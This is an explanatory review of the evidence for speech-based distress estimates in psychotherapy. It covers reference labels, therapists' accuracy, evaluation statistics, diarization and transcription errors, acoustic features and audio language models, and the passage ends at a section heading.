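# Estimating patient distress from speech in psychotherapy: the evidence for clinical use

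## What is a distress estimate, and why would a therapist want one?

A distress estimate is a number or category that software produces from a recording of someone's speech to indicate how distressed they are. Researchers are developing these estimates for psychotherapy because treatment consists largely of talk, and the patient's feelings during a session shape what the therapist does next. For example, a therapist might ask a patient about the past week during a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which they work together on the patient's unhelpful thoughts and habits. The patient says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and a screen beside the therapist shows a distress estimate of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

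*CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of CBT recordings for testing this kind of software, uses the same two words to explain what a transcript loses. The words signal something different in a flat, withdrawn voice than in a calm, steady one. But the 4 could also be a mistake, because the patient may be tired or may always talk that way. Before acting on the number, the therapist would need to know what it stands for and how often such numbers are right.

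### What the number is meant to capture

Researchers in this field mostly use "distress" to mean unpleasant feeling of any kind, graded by strength. Distress overlaps with several other things that software can try to detect in a voice, and confusing it with them causes a lot of trouble.

Psychologists often describe feelings on two dimensions, arousal and valence. Arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to agitated, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Arousal can change while valence barely does, as an experiment in Opladen, Tanck and colleagues (2023), *Body exposure and vocal analysis*, shows. Seventy-three healthy women first described neutral pictures aloud, then stood in their underwear in a mirrored cabin and talked about their bodies. On nine-point scales, their average arousal rose from 3.0 to 3.9, while their average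 rating of pleasantness went only from 5.9 to 6.0. Software that tracks arousal might well register the change, but the women's own ratings of valence give little reason to call it distress.

The opposite case, high distress with low arousal, is probably more worrying in a clinic. A patient who has lost hope may speak slowly and quietly. The five-point scale that Hu and colleagues use does not fit such a patient very well. Its second step describes "mild emotional activation", its third "clear emotional activation", and its fourth a person "struggling to maintain composure". The flat "I'm fine" shows no struggle, so even a careful listener could be unsure how to rate it.

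A distress score also doesn't identify the emotion. Fear, shame, grief and anger can all be scored as a 4, and a therapist would respond to each differently. The score is not a diagnosis either. It may cover only a ten-second answer, whereas depression is a pattern of symptoms that lasts at least two weeks. Someone with depression may be calm for most of an hour, while a recently bereaved person with no disorder may be in severe distress.

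Another distinction that applies to all the evidence is between felt distress, which is how distressed patients say they are, and expressed distress, which is how distressed they seem to someone who hears or sees them. Software that works from sound has access only to expressed distress, and whether it can estimate felt distress from that is an empirical question.

### Three ways to check a score

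Nobody can measure a person's distress directly, so researchers score the software against another rating, called the reference label. Its three main sources are the patient's own report, an observer's judgement, and physical measurements of the patient's body.

The best-known self-report in therapy sessions is the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), which the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe and the psychologist Arnold Lazarus introduced in 1966. In the original instructions, quoted in *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale* (Mattera and Zaboski, 2025), the patient rates their current anxiety from 0, for absolute calm, to 100, for the worst anxiety they have had or can imagine. Many therapists use 0 to 10 instead. The scale is used mostly in exposure therapy, where patients face what they fear in steps. If a patient rates one step 20 and the next 80, the therapist adds a step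 in between, and many therapists wait for the rating to fall by half before ending an exercise.

Mattera and Zaboski are sceptical of SUDS ratings, which look like an ideal reference label for speech software because patients give them aloud at known moments. Wolpe and Lazarus anchored the scale in anxiety but also recommended it for guilt and rejection, and therapists sometimes ask for current distress and sometimes for the peak during an exercise. Mattera and Zaboski describe a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps reporting 80 while touching a contaminated object. The therapist waits for the fear to subside, but questioning shows that the 80 reflects frustration and hopelessness about the treatment, with little acute fear of contamination. The 80 was arguably a fair rating of distress in the broad sense, but it misled the therapist, whose decision depended on the patient's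 fear.

Questionnaires cover longer periods. The Outcome Rating Scale, which *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* describes, is a single page with four 10-centimetre lines for the patient's individual, relational, social and general well-being since the last session. The patient marks each line, and the distance from the left end gives a score from 0 (poor) to 10 (good). The Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45) has 45 items, such as "I feel lonely", and a total from 0 to 180, where higher is worse. A total above 63 indicates clinical distress and a change of 14 points or more is meaningful, according to *A latent profile analysis of relationship satisfaction and self‐regulation among low‐income participants*, a study that used the OQ-45 with couples. Therapists can use either form to check a score for a whole session or month, but not a score for a single sentence.

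Patients can also misreport their own distress, by mistake or on purpose. *Assessments and measures in psychotherapy research* (Schwartz, Uhl and Atzil-Slonim, 2023) lists limited self-insight, habitual ways of answering and biased memory among the weaknesses of questionnaires. When the psychologists Blanchard, Love and Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients, 54% said they had lied to their therapist about how bad they felt, according to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*.

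Much of the speech research uses an observer's rating, in which somebody listens to a clip and scores the patient's distress. This avoids relying on the patient's candour, but the observer and the software have the same evidence. If a patient hides distress well, both will give a low score, and their agreement will make the software look accurate.

The remaining option is to measure the patient's body. A heart-rate monitor gives a continuous reading that doesn't depend on what the patient is willing to admit. But heart rate rises with joy as well as with fear and anger (*Psychophysiological Indicators for Modeling User Experience in Interactive Digital Entertainment*). Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, review decades of work on fear in which some patients reported intense fear with a normal or low heart rate and others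 showed the reverse. Drugs called beta-blockers can slow the heart and steady trembling hands without necessarily reducing anxiety. More recently, *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, an experiment with simulated heights in virtual reality, detected no correlation between the fear people reported and their physiological responses.

The three checks can disagree about the same moment. Suppose the patient who said "I'm fine" rates herself 20 out of 100 on the SUDS because she does not want to make a fuss. A supervisor who listens to the recording gives her 4 out of 5. Her pulse is 66, but she takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The software's estimate of 4 is exactly right if the researchers had chosen the supervisor's rating as the reference label, badly wrong if they had chosen the patient's own rating, and unsupported if they had chosen her pulse.

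Hu and colleagues describe a real disagreement of this sort. In one of their recordings, a therapist collects SUDS ratings for imagined situations involving a car. When asked about starting it, the patient answers, calmly and with a laugh, "That's a nine." The reference label for expressed distress in that turn (one uninterrupted stretch of speech by one speaker) is 1, the lowest on the scale. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because the nine refers to a situation she is not in. A researcher who used every spoken SUDS number as the label for the sentence around it would wrongly record a serious error by any software that answered 1.

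### How well therapists manage without it

Therapists already listen for mismatches between a patient's words and voice, and some treatment manuals include instructions for responding to them. *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology*, a review of trials, describes a short therapy for depressed patients with heart disease. The therapist uses nonverbal signs to form a hypothesis about the patient's state, points out where the signs differ from what the patient has said, and lets the patient correct the hypothesis. A therapist needs no equipment for this kind of intervention, which could be as simple as saying, "You say you're fine, but you sound flat."

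The most direct evidence here on the accuracy of therapists' hypotheses comes from *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019). After every session, 93 clients at a university rated the emotions they had felt during it, and their 62 therapists rated what they thought the clients had felt. The therapists tracked changes in their clients' emotions, and did so better for negative emotions than for positive ones. But they consistently overestimated negative emotions and underestimated positive ones, and their own feelings influenced their estimates. When they misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms at the next session, though this correlation cannot show that the misjudgement did the harm. Because the ratings covered whole sessions, they don't show how well a therapist reads a particular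 sentence.

Ordinary clinical training may not improve emotion recognition much. *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy during 1.5 years of psychotherapy education* reports no improvement compared with a control group. Special computer exercises did help in a randomized study of 68 trainees by Döllinger, Högman and colleagues (2023), *Trainee psychotherapists' emotion recognition accuracy improves after training*. Recognizing an expression is also not the same as knowing what a person feels. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, tested 101 people on both and found only a weak link, so software that scores well on emotion recognition may not understand patients.

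Therapists do much worse at tracking distress over weeks. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009) searched the files of a university counselling centre for clients whose OQ-45 total had risen by at least 14 points since their first session. They then read the therapist's note on the session with the higher score. Of 70 notes, 15 (21%) recorded that the client was worse. Another 41 did not comment on progress, and two recorded an improvement. Because comparing sessions weeks apart might have been too hard, Hatfield and colleagues also looked for rises of 30 points or more between one session and the next. Only 13 of the 41 notes on those sessions (32%) mentioned that the client was worse.

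A therapist can notice something and not write it down, so these percentages probably understate what therapists knew. Michael Lambert, who has tracked patients' progress at Brigham Young University for decades, describes a study that avoided this problem by asking therapists directly for predictions (*Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress*, 2016). Of the 550 clients, 7.6% ended treatment worse than they began. The licensed professionals had identified none of these clients in advance, and the trainees had identified one. Simple rules applied to clients' questionnaire answers identified 85% of them. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005) reports the same figure for questionnaire rules by the third treatment session.

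The case for some kind of aid is strongest for noticing slow decline, which therapists do worst. It is less clear that the aid should use speech, because Lambert's questionnaire takes patients five minutes. A distress estimate would have to detect something the questionnaire misses, or work where patients will not or cannot fill one in.

### Four uses, and what each would have to prove

Showing the therapist a distress estimate on a screen during the session is only one way to use it, and the hardest to justify. The estimate has to be right about a particular patient in a particular speaking turn, within seconds, and nobody can replay the recording to check it. It also has to help the therapist. A correct score adds nothing if she has already noticed what it shows, and a wrong one may draw her attention away from the patient at a bad moment. Evidence for live use would therefore have to include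 trials in which some therapists see the scores and others do not.

Errors matter less when the estimates are reviewed after the session. A therapist or supervisor looks at a chart of estimated distress over the hour and jumps to the peaks. If a peak turns out to be a cough or a joke, they have lost a minute. The software needs to rank moments well enough that the important ones are usually near the top. Researchers already analyse sessions in bulk in a related way. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* covers 1,573 sessions, links therapists' empathy to how much clients later disclose, and suggests using the method to train therapists.

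To track distress across weeks, a therapist would compare each session's score with the same patient's earlier scores, such as March against January. The score should change when the patient's state changes and otherwise remain stable, even if the patient has a new microphone or a head cold. The OQ-45 has a 14-point threshold for distinguishing real change from noise. A distress estimate would need its own threshold before a therapist could interpret a drop from 3.4 to 2.9.

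Screening looks for people who may need help and are not yet in care, for instance among callers to a telephone service. The software has no earlier recording of the caller, so it can only compare the caller with other people and cannot tell whether a flat voice is habitual or new. Most people in such a group may have no disorder, so even a modest false-alarm rate would flag many of them wrongly. The relevant evidence comes from comparing the tool's results with proper clinical assessments in the kind of population it will be used to screen.

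Software that does well at one of these tasks may fail at the others. It might correctly distinguish patients who are more distressed on average from those who are less so, yet miss every change in an individual patient's distress. It could then help somewhat with screening but would be useless as a live cue.

### The statistics behind the claims

Studies of distress estimates report their results in a handful of statistics, and these can give quite different impressions of the same software.

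Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such relation) to 1 (both rise together). Suppose a patient rates her distress 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four successive sessions, and the software gives 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, because the software's score goes up by one each time hers goes up by two. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. Opladen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between the women's rise in average vocal pitch and the arousal they reported, so the two shared about 9% of their variation. Mattera and Zaboski cite a similar correlation, 0.31, between SUDS ratings and an established anxiety questionnaire among 61 trauma patients.

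Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, in the units of the scale. In the example with four sessions, the errors are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 1.5 points, despite the perfect correlation. Mean absolute error can be low even when the software detects nothing. If eight of ten turns are labeled 2, one is labeled 1 and one is labeled 4, software that outputs 2 every time has a mean absolute error of only 0.3.

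Kappa deals with agreement that would arise by luck. Say two listeners sort 100 clips into "distressed" and "not distressed", each puts 20 in the distressed pile, and they agree on 84 clips. That sounds impressive until one works out that two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree on 68. The listeners beat chance by 16 clips out of a possible 32, so kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5.$$

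A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For scales with ordered steps, researchers often use a weighted version, in which confusing a 1 with a 5 lowers the score much more than confusing a 1 with a 2.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but handles any number of raters, including raters who skip some clips. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would result from shuffling the ratings at random. If the raters disagree half as much as shuffled ratings would, alpha is 0.5. In Hu and colleagues' study, five experts with clinical, counselling and research backgrounds rated the same 194 clips using the same definitions. Their alpha was 0.439, which means they disagreed about 56% as much as shuffled ratings would. The weighted kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.441.

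Sensitivity and specificity apply when the output is a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. In Lambert's study, about 42 of the 550 clients got worse. The rules flagged about 36 of them, a sensitivity of 85%, while the professionals' sensitivity was zero. Suppose the rules also flagged 100 of the 508 clients who did not get worse. The specificity would be 408 out of 508, or about 80%, and the therapists would receive 100 false alerts along with the 36 correct ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the clients who were getting worse. The hypothetical 100 false alerts are realistic, because they would bring the share of clients flagged to about a quarter, and in Lambert's clinical trials the share of patients predicted to have a bad outcome ranged from about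 18% to more than 40%, depending on the clinic.

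## How does software turn speech into a distress score?

To turn speech into a distress score, the software separates the patient's voice from the therapist's, transcribes the words, cuts the recording into turns, measures each patient turn and converts the measurements into a number. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. For example, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiaWhisper-DPO* that if the software confuses the two speakers, the program that then decides who is the clinician cannot correct the error.

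To illustrate the steps, suppose the patient follows her flat "I'm fine" with "Um, it was a quiet week." Her answer lasts four seconds, and the therapist murmurs "mm-hm" halfway through.

### Recording the session and separating the speakers

How a session is recorded affects the result. Sound level falls by roughly 6 decibels when the distance from the speaker doubles, so a patient who leans back can seem to have gone quiet. Video-call software often evens out the volume, which hides real changes in loudness. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies*, hung two microphones from the ceiling of each office in a university counselling centre and pointed one at the therapist's usual seat. Their system rates therapists' skills, not patients' distress, but its early steps are the same. Eberhardt, Vehlen and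 colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, used only one microphone per session, so both voices were on a single track.

Speaker diarization identifies who spoke when. In a typical system, the software discards silence and noise, cuts the remaining speech into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Pieces from the same person should have similar numbers, so the software keeps merging the most similar groups of pieces until only two groups are left.

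Researchers usually report the accuracy of this step as a diarization error rate, in which every quantity is a length of time:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{silence labeled as speech} + \text{missed speech} + \text{speech given to the wrong person}}{\text{total speech}}$$

Flemotomos and colleagues' system had an error rate of 21.0% when detecting who spoke when in 20 counselling sessions. Silence labelled as speech accounted for 13.7 percentage points, missed speech for 0.4 and speech attributed to the wrong person for 6.9. This last error would affect nearly three minutes of a session with 40 minutes of speech. Most of the silence error arose because the system was designed to join stretches by the same speaker across gaps of up to a second, since longer stretches are easier to transcribe. That makes sense for a tool that analyses words, but a distress estimate may depend on the pauses.

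Other figures from therapy are similar on average. *Supervised Speaker Diarization Using Random Forests* (Fürer, Schenk and colleagues, 2020) cites two from earlier research. *Relative Applicability of Diverse Automatic Speech Recognition Platforms* (Zeeshan, Bogue and Asghar, 2025) reports a much wider range for transcription tools tested on clips of one to ten minutes.

| Recordings | Diarization error rate | Source |
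|---|---|---|
| Motivational interviewing, a therapy often used for addiction | 18.1% | Earlier study cited by Fürer and colleagues |
| Couple therapy | 27.6% | Earlier study cited by Fürer and colleagues |
| University counselling, 20 sessions | 21.0% | Flemotomos and colleagues |
| University counselling, 92 later sessions | 17.7% | Flemotomos and colleagues |
| Nine clips from three psychiatric sessions | 2–32% | Zeeshan and colleagues |

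These rates are only roughly comparable, because scoring rules differ. Flemotomos and colleagues follow a common practice of ignoring errors within a quarter of a second of a speaker change, and stricter rules give higher rates. Error rates also depend on the kind of conversation. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that pyannote, a widely used free program for diarization, had an error rate of at most 6.8% in orderly council meetings but 17–22% in noisier committee sessions where people talked over each other. With stricter scoring, *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) reports error rates of 19.0% for general conversation and 31.5% for medical conversation. pyannote's published results therefore give a clinic little idea of what to expect. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large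 Language Models*, about a tool used in Kenya, relies on such published results and gives no error rate for its own 52 sessions, because nobody had marked by hand who was speaking.

Averages can also hide complete failures. In a few of Flemotomos and colleagues' sessions, the software attributed more than 45% of the speech to the wrong person, which is little better than guessing. The transcribers had reported no problem with the sound in those sessions. Similar voices are a likely cause. When Fürer and colleagues tested their method on artificial dialogues made from audiobooks, it confused speakers of the same sex about twice as often as speakers of different sexes (3.6% of the time, against 1.7%).

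*Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (Colonel, Katzman and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulties particular to therapy. Murmurs like the therapist's "mm-hm" overlap with the other person's speech, the two people may take on each other's tone, and the patient's voice changes with mood. Colonel and colleagues used a standard set of programs to delete the clinician from 48 psychiatric and therapy recordings, which averaged 42 minutes. Annotators found clinician speech remaining in all but nine. An average of 23 seconds remained per recording, and the true figure was higher because the annotators did not count murmurs. Although brief, this speech was spread over an average of 11 places, each of which could distort the score for a patient turn.

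The software must also decide which of the two voices is the patient's. Flemotomos and colleagues compared each speaker's words with the typical language of therapists and clients. This worked in all 112 test sessions when a human had separated the speakers. With automatic separation, it failed in seven sessions where the separation step had already badly mixed up the two people. Eberhardt and colleagues had assistants pick out at least ten seconds of each voice by hand, which takes time but ties each label to a known voice. Li and colleagues trained a single model to transcribe the words and assign the roles together. On real Chinese interviews with electronically disguised voices, it assigned 76% of turns to the right person, compared with 51% for a system built on pyannote. The disguise may have made the task harder than it would be in a clinic.

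Some failures are easy to detect automatically. Flemotomos and colleagues' system produces no report if either person accounts for less than 10% of the speech, since this usually means that diarization has failed. This check blocked reports for 16 of the 112 test sessions. It would also block the report for a session in which the patient felt too low to say much, when a therapist might particularly want a distress estimate.

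### Transcribing the words and cutting the turns

Transcription errors are common in therapy recordings. The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Flemotomos and colleagues report rates of 38.1% and 31.6% for their two sets of test sessions. Eberhardt and colleagues compared transcripts from a version of Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition software, with 342 manual transcripts of German sessions and found an average rate of 26.8%. *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (Marie, Bertin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 30% for follow-up phone calls with French patients who had attempted suicide. The software transcribed about another 12% of the words correctly but gave them to the wrong speaker. A language model that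 corrected the transcripts afterwards reduced this share to just under 10%.

A transcript with these error rates can still convey what a session was about. Eberhardt and colleagues found that the automatic and manual versions of a sentence were usually close in meaning. But some of the lost detail could be relevant to distress. Whisper is trained to produce tidy text, so it would probably drop the "um" from the patient's answer. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), it initially caught only 7% of the most common filler words, such as "uh", though further training raised this to 63%.

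Transcription software can miss quiet speech. *WhisperD* (2025) describes cases in which Whisper returned nothing because a person with dementia was speaking in a low voice. The software can also add words. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, it produced "the boy the boy the boy the boy" from a picture description and found speech in background chatter. A worse mistake appears in *Exploiting Large Language Models for Diagnosing Autism Associated Language Disorders*, in an interview where the interviewee mentions a friend called Carrie. Google's software apparently turned the name into "the miscarriage" and attributed the line to the examiner. Any system that scored the words would probably rate that moment as far more distressing than it was.

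The rules for dividing speech into turns also affect what gets scored. Hu and colleagues joined stretches of speech by the same speaker that were less than five seconds apart, and dropped patient turns shorter than two seconds to remove words like "yeah" and "okay". These rules would keep the four-second answer, but would have removed it if the patient had said only "I'm fine". Half of the 1,802 remaining turns were longer than 9.8 seconds, which is long enough for a patient to go from crying to joking, but each turn gets only one score.

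Cutting the recording this way also removes the silence before an answer. Hu and colleagues note that a long pause after a difficult question can be a sign of avoidance, but a clip that starts with the patient's first word omits it. Software could calculate its length from the times at which the therapist stops and the patient starts, although Whisper's times are unreliable where people talk over each other. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of pauses in people with disordered thinking, used software to remove the clinicians' speech, and the researchers then checked the result by hand.

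### Measuring the voice

The oldest established way to analyse a turn is to measure physical properties of the voice. Rochman and Amir (2013), in *Examining in-session expressions of emotions with speech/vocal acoustic measures*, introduced therapy researchers to this method and recommended using it alongside patients' reports and observers' ratings.

Fundamental frequency (f0) is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. Software finds it by measuring how long the sound wave takes to repeat. If the wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, f0 is 200 hertz (Hz). If the voice is creaky, the software can mistakenly count two vibrations as one and give 100 Hz instead. Software estimates loudness from the energy of the signal. Speech rate is the number of syllables or words per second, and a pause is any silence longer than a chosen length, often about a quarter of a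 second.

Jitter is the irregularity in timing from one vibration to the next. In its simplest version,

$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\text{average difference between neighbouring periods}}{\text{average period}},$$

where a period is the length of one vibration. If the periods average 5 milliseconds and neighbouring ones differ by 0.05 milliseconds, jitter is 1%. Shimmer is the same calculation for the height of the wave instead of its length. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy in the regular part of the voice with the energy in everything else. At 20 decibels, the regular part has 100 times as much energy. A breathy or hoarse voice has a lower ratio, but so does a clear voice recorded next to a fan.

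With so many possible measurements, a researcher who tries enough of them will by chance find one that seems to work. A group led by the engineer Florian Eyben proposed a standard selection, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS), partly to make studies easier to compare. The software tracks 25 properties through the turn, including f0, loudness, jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, then summarises them with averages, measures of variability and similar statistics. This produces 88 numbers for each turn, regardless of its length.

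Many research groups still choose their own measurements. Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, used 82 features of the voice and the words. They took many of the voice measurements with Praat, a free speech-analysis program. They adjusted all recordings to a common volume, which removes differences in loudness between microphones but also any sign that one person spoke more quietly than another. A few features are estimates from other software, such as a sarcasm detector that is about 70% accurate.

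To turn these measurements into a score, researchers usually train a statistical model on clips that people have already rated. The model learns which combinations of measurements go with high ratings, but the limitations of the clips also limit the model. The arousal index in *Evaluation of the Severity of Major Depression Using a Voice Index* came from recordings of ten actors. Of 10,039 clips, the researchers used 1,112 with low arousal and 1,692 with high arousal, and left out everything in between. An index built this way may not be very good at grading a patient who is moderately upset.

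### Correcting for the patient's usual voice

People's voices differ so much that a raw pitch reading reveals little about how someone feels. Software can correct for this by comparing each turn with the same person's other speech. Suppose the patient's f0 averages 200 Hz, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far her turns typically stray from the average) of 20 Hz. Later in the session, she talks about her sister at 230 Hz. The difference can be expressed in standard deviations, as a *z*-score, or in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano:

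$$z = \frac{230 - 200}{20} = 1.5, \qquad 12 \log_2 \frac{230}{200} \approx 2.4 \text{ semitones}.$$

Semitones measure pitch changes as ratios, which is how people hear them. If a man's voice rises from 110 to 140 Hz, it goes up 4.2 semitones and the change sounds much larger than a rise from 200 to 230 Hz, although both are 30 Hz. The *z*-score accounts for how much a person's pitch normally varies. For a patient who speaks in more of a monotone, with a standard deviation of 10 Hz, the rise from 200 to 230 Hz would give a *z* of 3.

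A *z* of 1.5 isn't especially rare. If the patient's pitch follows a bell curve, about 7% of her turns will be at least that high, or about four turns in a session of 60. The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline comes from the same session and she is upset throughout, her average might be 225 Hz, and the turn about her sister would get a *z* of only 0.25.

Even with a perfect baseline, the software can't determine why her pitch rose. She would get the same 230 Hz, and so the same *z*, whether she was close to tears, excited about her sister's wedding or laughing as she told the story. Background noise, such as vacuuming in the corridor, could also have raised her pitch, because people speak at a higher pitch as well as more loudly when they talk over noise (the Lombard effect).

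Diarization errors can hide a real change. Suppose the therapist's voice is 110 Hz and a quarter of the voiced sound in the clip is his. The average is then (3 × 230 + 110) / 4 = 200 Hz, and the patient's *z*-score drops to 0.

In 2014, Daniel Bone, Chi-Chun Lee and Shrikanth Narayanan built a method that rates vocal arousal entirely by comparison with the speaker's baseline. It follows fixed rules, so it doesn't need to learn from clips with arousal ratings. It uses only pitch (on a logarithmic scale), loudness and the ratio of high-frequency energy (above 500 Hz) to low-frequency energy (below 500 Hz). This ratio tends to rise when a voice becomes tense or forceful.

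For each feature, the method calculates the fraction *F* of the speaker's baseline speech that has a lower value than the turn, and scores the turn 2*F* − 1. The baseline is preferably speech known to be neutral. A turn higher than all of the baseline scores 1, one in the middle scores 0 and one lower than all of it scores −1. If the patient's pitch is higher than in 90% of her baseline speech, her loudness higher than in 60% and her frequency balance higher than in 75%, the three scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5.

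The final rating is a weighted average of the three. A feature's weight is the rank correlation between its scores and the mean of all three features' scores, so a feature that moves with the others counts for more. With weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, for instance, the rating would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 0.59.$$

A therapist could see exactly where this number came from, a big advantage over most later methods. The weighting helps when one feature is faulty, for example because the patient has moved away from the microphone. It doesn't help with the vacuum cleaner, because talking over noise tends to raise all three features together. The method rates arousal, so a flat, hopeless "I'm fine" would probably get the same low score as a contented one. *An investigation of vocal arousal dynamics in child-psychologist interactions* (Bone,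 Lee and colleagues, 2014) put the rating to a more suitable use, studying how the arousal of a child and a psychologist changed together during autism assessments.

### Letting the software learn what to measure

A newer approach leaves the choice of measurements to a neural network. One of the best-known is wav2vec 2.0, which researchers at Facebook released in 2020. It learns from large amounts of recorded speech without transcripts or emotion ratings.

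The network first converts the sound into one vector (a list of numbers) for every 20 milliseconds. During training, it has to fill in stretches that the training program has hidden. For each hidden moment, it uses the surrounding speech to make a prediction *c*, and then has to pick out the true piece of sound *q* from among 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. Training reduces the loss

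$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(c,q)/\tau}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s(c,q')/\tau}},$$

where *s* is the similarity between two vectors, *τ* is a constant and the sum runs over the true piece and the decoys. The loss is small when the prediction is much closer to the true piece than to any decoy. Nobody programs the network to measure pitch or rhythm, but information about them can help it fill the gaps.

The patient's four-second answer becomes about 200 vectors, each with 768 numbers in the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0. A common next step is to average them into a single vector and train a small model on top:

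$$\text{score} = b + w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{768} h_{768},$$

where the *h* values describe the turn and the small model learns *b* and the weights *w* from rated clips. The large network can stay as it is, so researchers need far fewer ratings than they would to train everything from scratch. Lyberatos and colleagues describe a study that used this approach to separate stressed from unstressed speech, though their own measured features did slightly better on the same recordings.

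The drawback is that the 768 numbers are hard to interpret individually. They carry information about the words, the speaker's identity and the room, as well as the tone of voice. If most of the distressed clips in the training data come from a few patients, the small model may learn to recognize those patients. It would then do well on new clips of the same people and badly on clips of anyone else. Researchers can guard against this by putting all of each patient's recordings in either the training data or the test data, as Li and colleagues did with their Chinese interviews.

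### Audio language models

An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as well as text as input. Most have three parts. An encoder converts the sound into vectors, an adapter translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

Many audio language models borrow their encoder from Whisper. In the version that Li and colleagues use, it produces 1,500 vectors for every 30 seconds of sound, each with 1,280 numbers. The patient's answer again becomes 200 vectors. A language model normally works with vectors that stand for words or parts of words, and these usually have a different length. A simple adapter might join every four sound vectors end to end and multiply the result by a matrix *W*:

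$$e_j = W\,[h_{4j-3};\, h_{4j-2};\, h_{4j-1};\, h_{4j}] + b.$$

This leaves 50 vectors *e* of the right length, which the language model processes like 50 more words in its prompt. The builders train the adapter, and sometimes the other parts, on tasks such as transcribing speech and answering questions about it.

The prompt defines the task. Hu and colleagues gave each model the audio of a patient turn, the text of the three previous turns and the definitions of their five-point scale, and asked for a single whole number. The language model calculates how probable each possible next word or symbol is, then selects one, such as "4". Some models do not reliably keep to the requested format. Colonel and colleagues, who used audio language models to look for leftover speech in their edited recordings, had to drop two models for this reason.

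A single audio language model can take account of the words, the voice and the conversation so far, which is its main attraction for therapy. In principle, it could recognize that "That's a nine" refers to an imagined car journey and that the patient is laughing. But Whisper's encoder was trained for transcription, and the correct transcript of "I'm fine" is the same in any tone of voice, so the training did little to make it preserve tone. Some developers have tried to address this. SALMONN, an early audio language model, adds a second encoder to Whisper's for aspects of sound other than words. The more recent Qwen3-Omni has a new encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio.

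The models have also had little training in rating distress. Of the ten that Hu and colleagues tested, only three had documentation showing that their training included emotion recognition. The usual emotion recognition datasets consist of short, isolated utterances with labels such as "angry" or "sad", and none come from therapy. The models therefore have to rely largely on the wording of the scale to determine which speech should score a 4.

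Hu and colleagues' prompt also contains no recording of the patient's usual voice, because it supplies the earlier turns only as text. The model therefore cannot distinguish a patient who always speaks at a pitch of 230 Hz from one whose voice has just risen 2.4 semitones to reach it.

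## Does the voice show how distressed a person feels?

A person's voice gives a little information about how distressed they feel. Stress tends to raise a speaker's pitch slightly, and people's words offer some clue to their mood. Neither link is strong enough to show how a particular person feels at a given moment. The clearest evidence comes from outside therapy, where researchers can put volunteers under stress or ask people to rate their feelings just before they record a message.

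### Pitch under stress

The most consistent vocal sign of stress is a higher average f0. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of healthy adults, excluding any that used actors. Average f0 rose under stress in 15 of 19 studies. It also rose in six of ten studies of mental effort, which used tasks such as memory tests or simulated flights. A patient struggling to remember a date may therefore sound a little like a stressed one.

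Other features were less dependable. Loudness usually went up in the few studies that measured it, but results for speech rate were mixed, and most studies found no change in jitter or shimmer. Angry people spoke faster in two studies, but Schewski and colleagues found no consistent pattern for fear and anxiety. Their nine studies of negative emotion covered anger, anxiety, fear and responses to threat, but not sadness or hopelessness, which therapists often see.

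The figure of 15 out of 19 also mainly concerns stressful situations. Only six of the 39 studies used self-reports to confirm that people felt the way the researchers intended, and 19 used neither self-reports nor physical measures to check. In those 19 studies, the researchers assumed that an exam or a difficult task had stressed everyone who took part.

### A bad mood without a change in the voice

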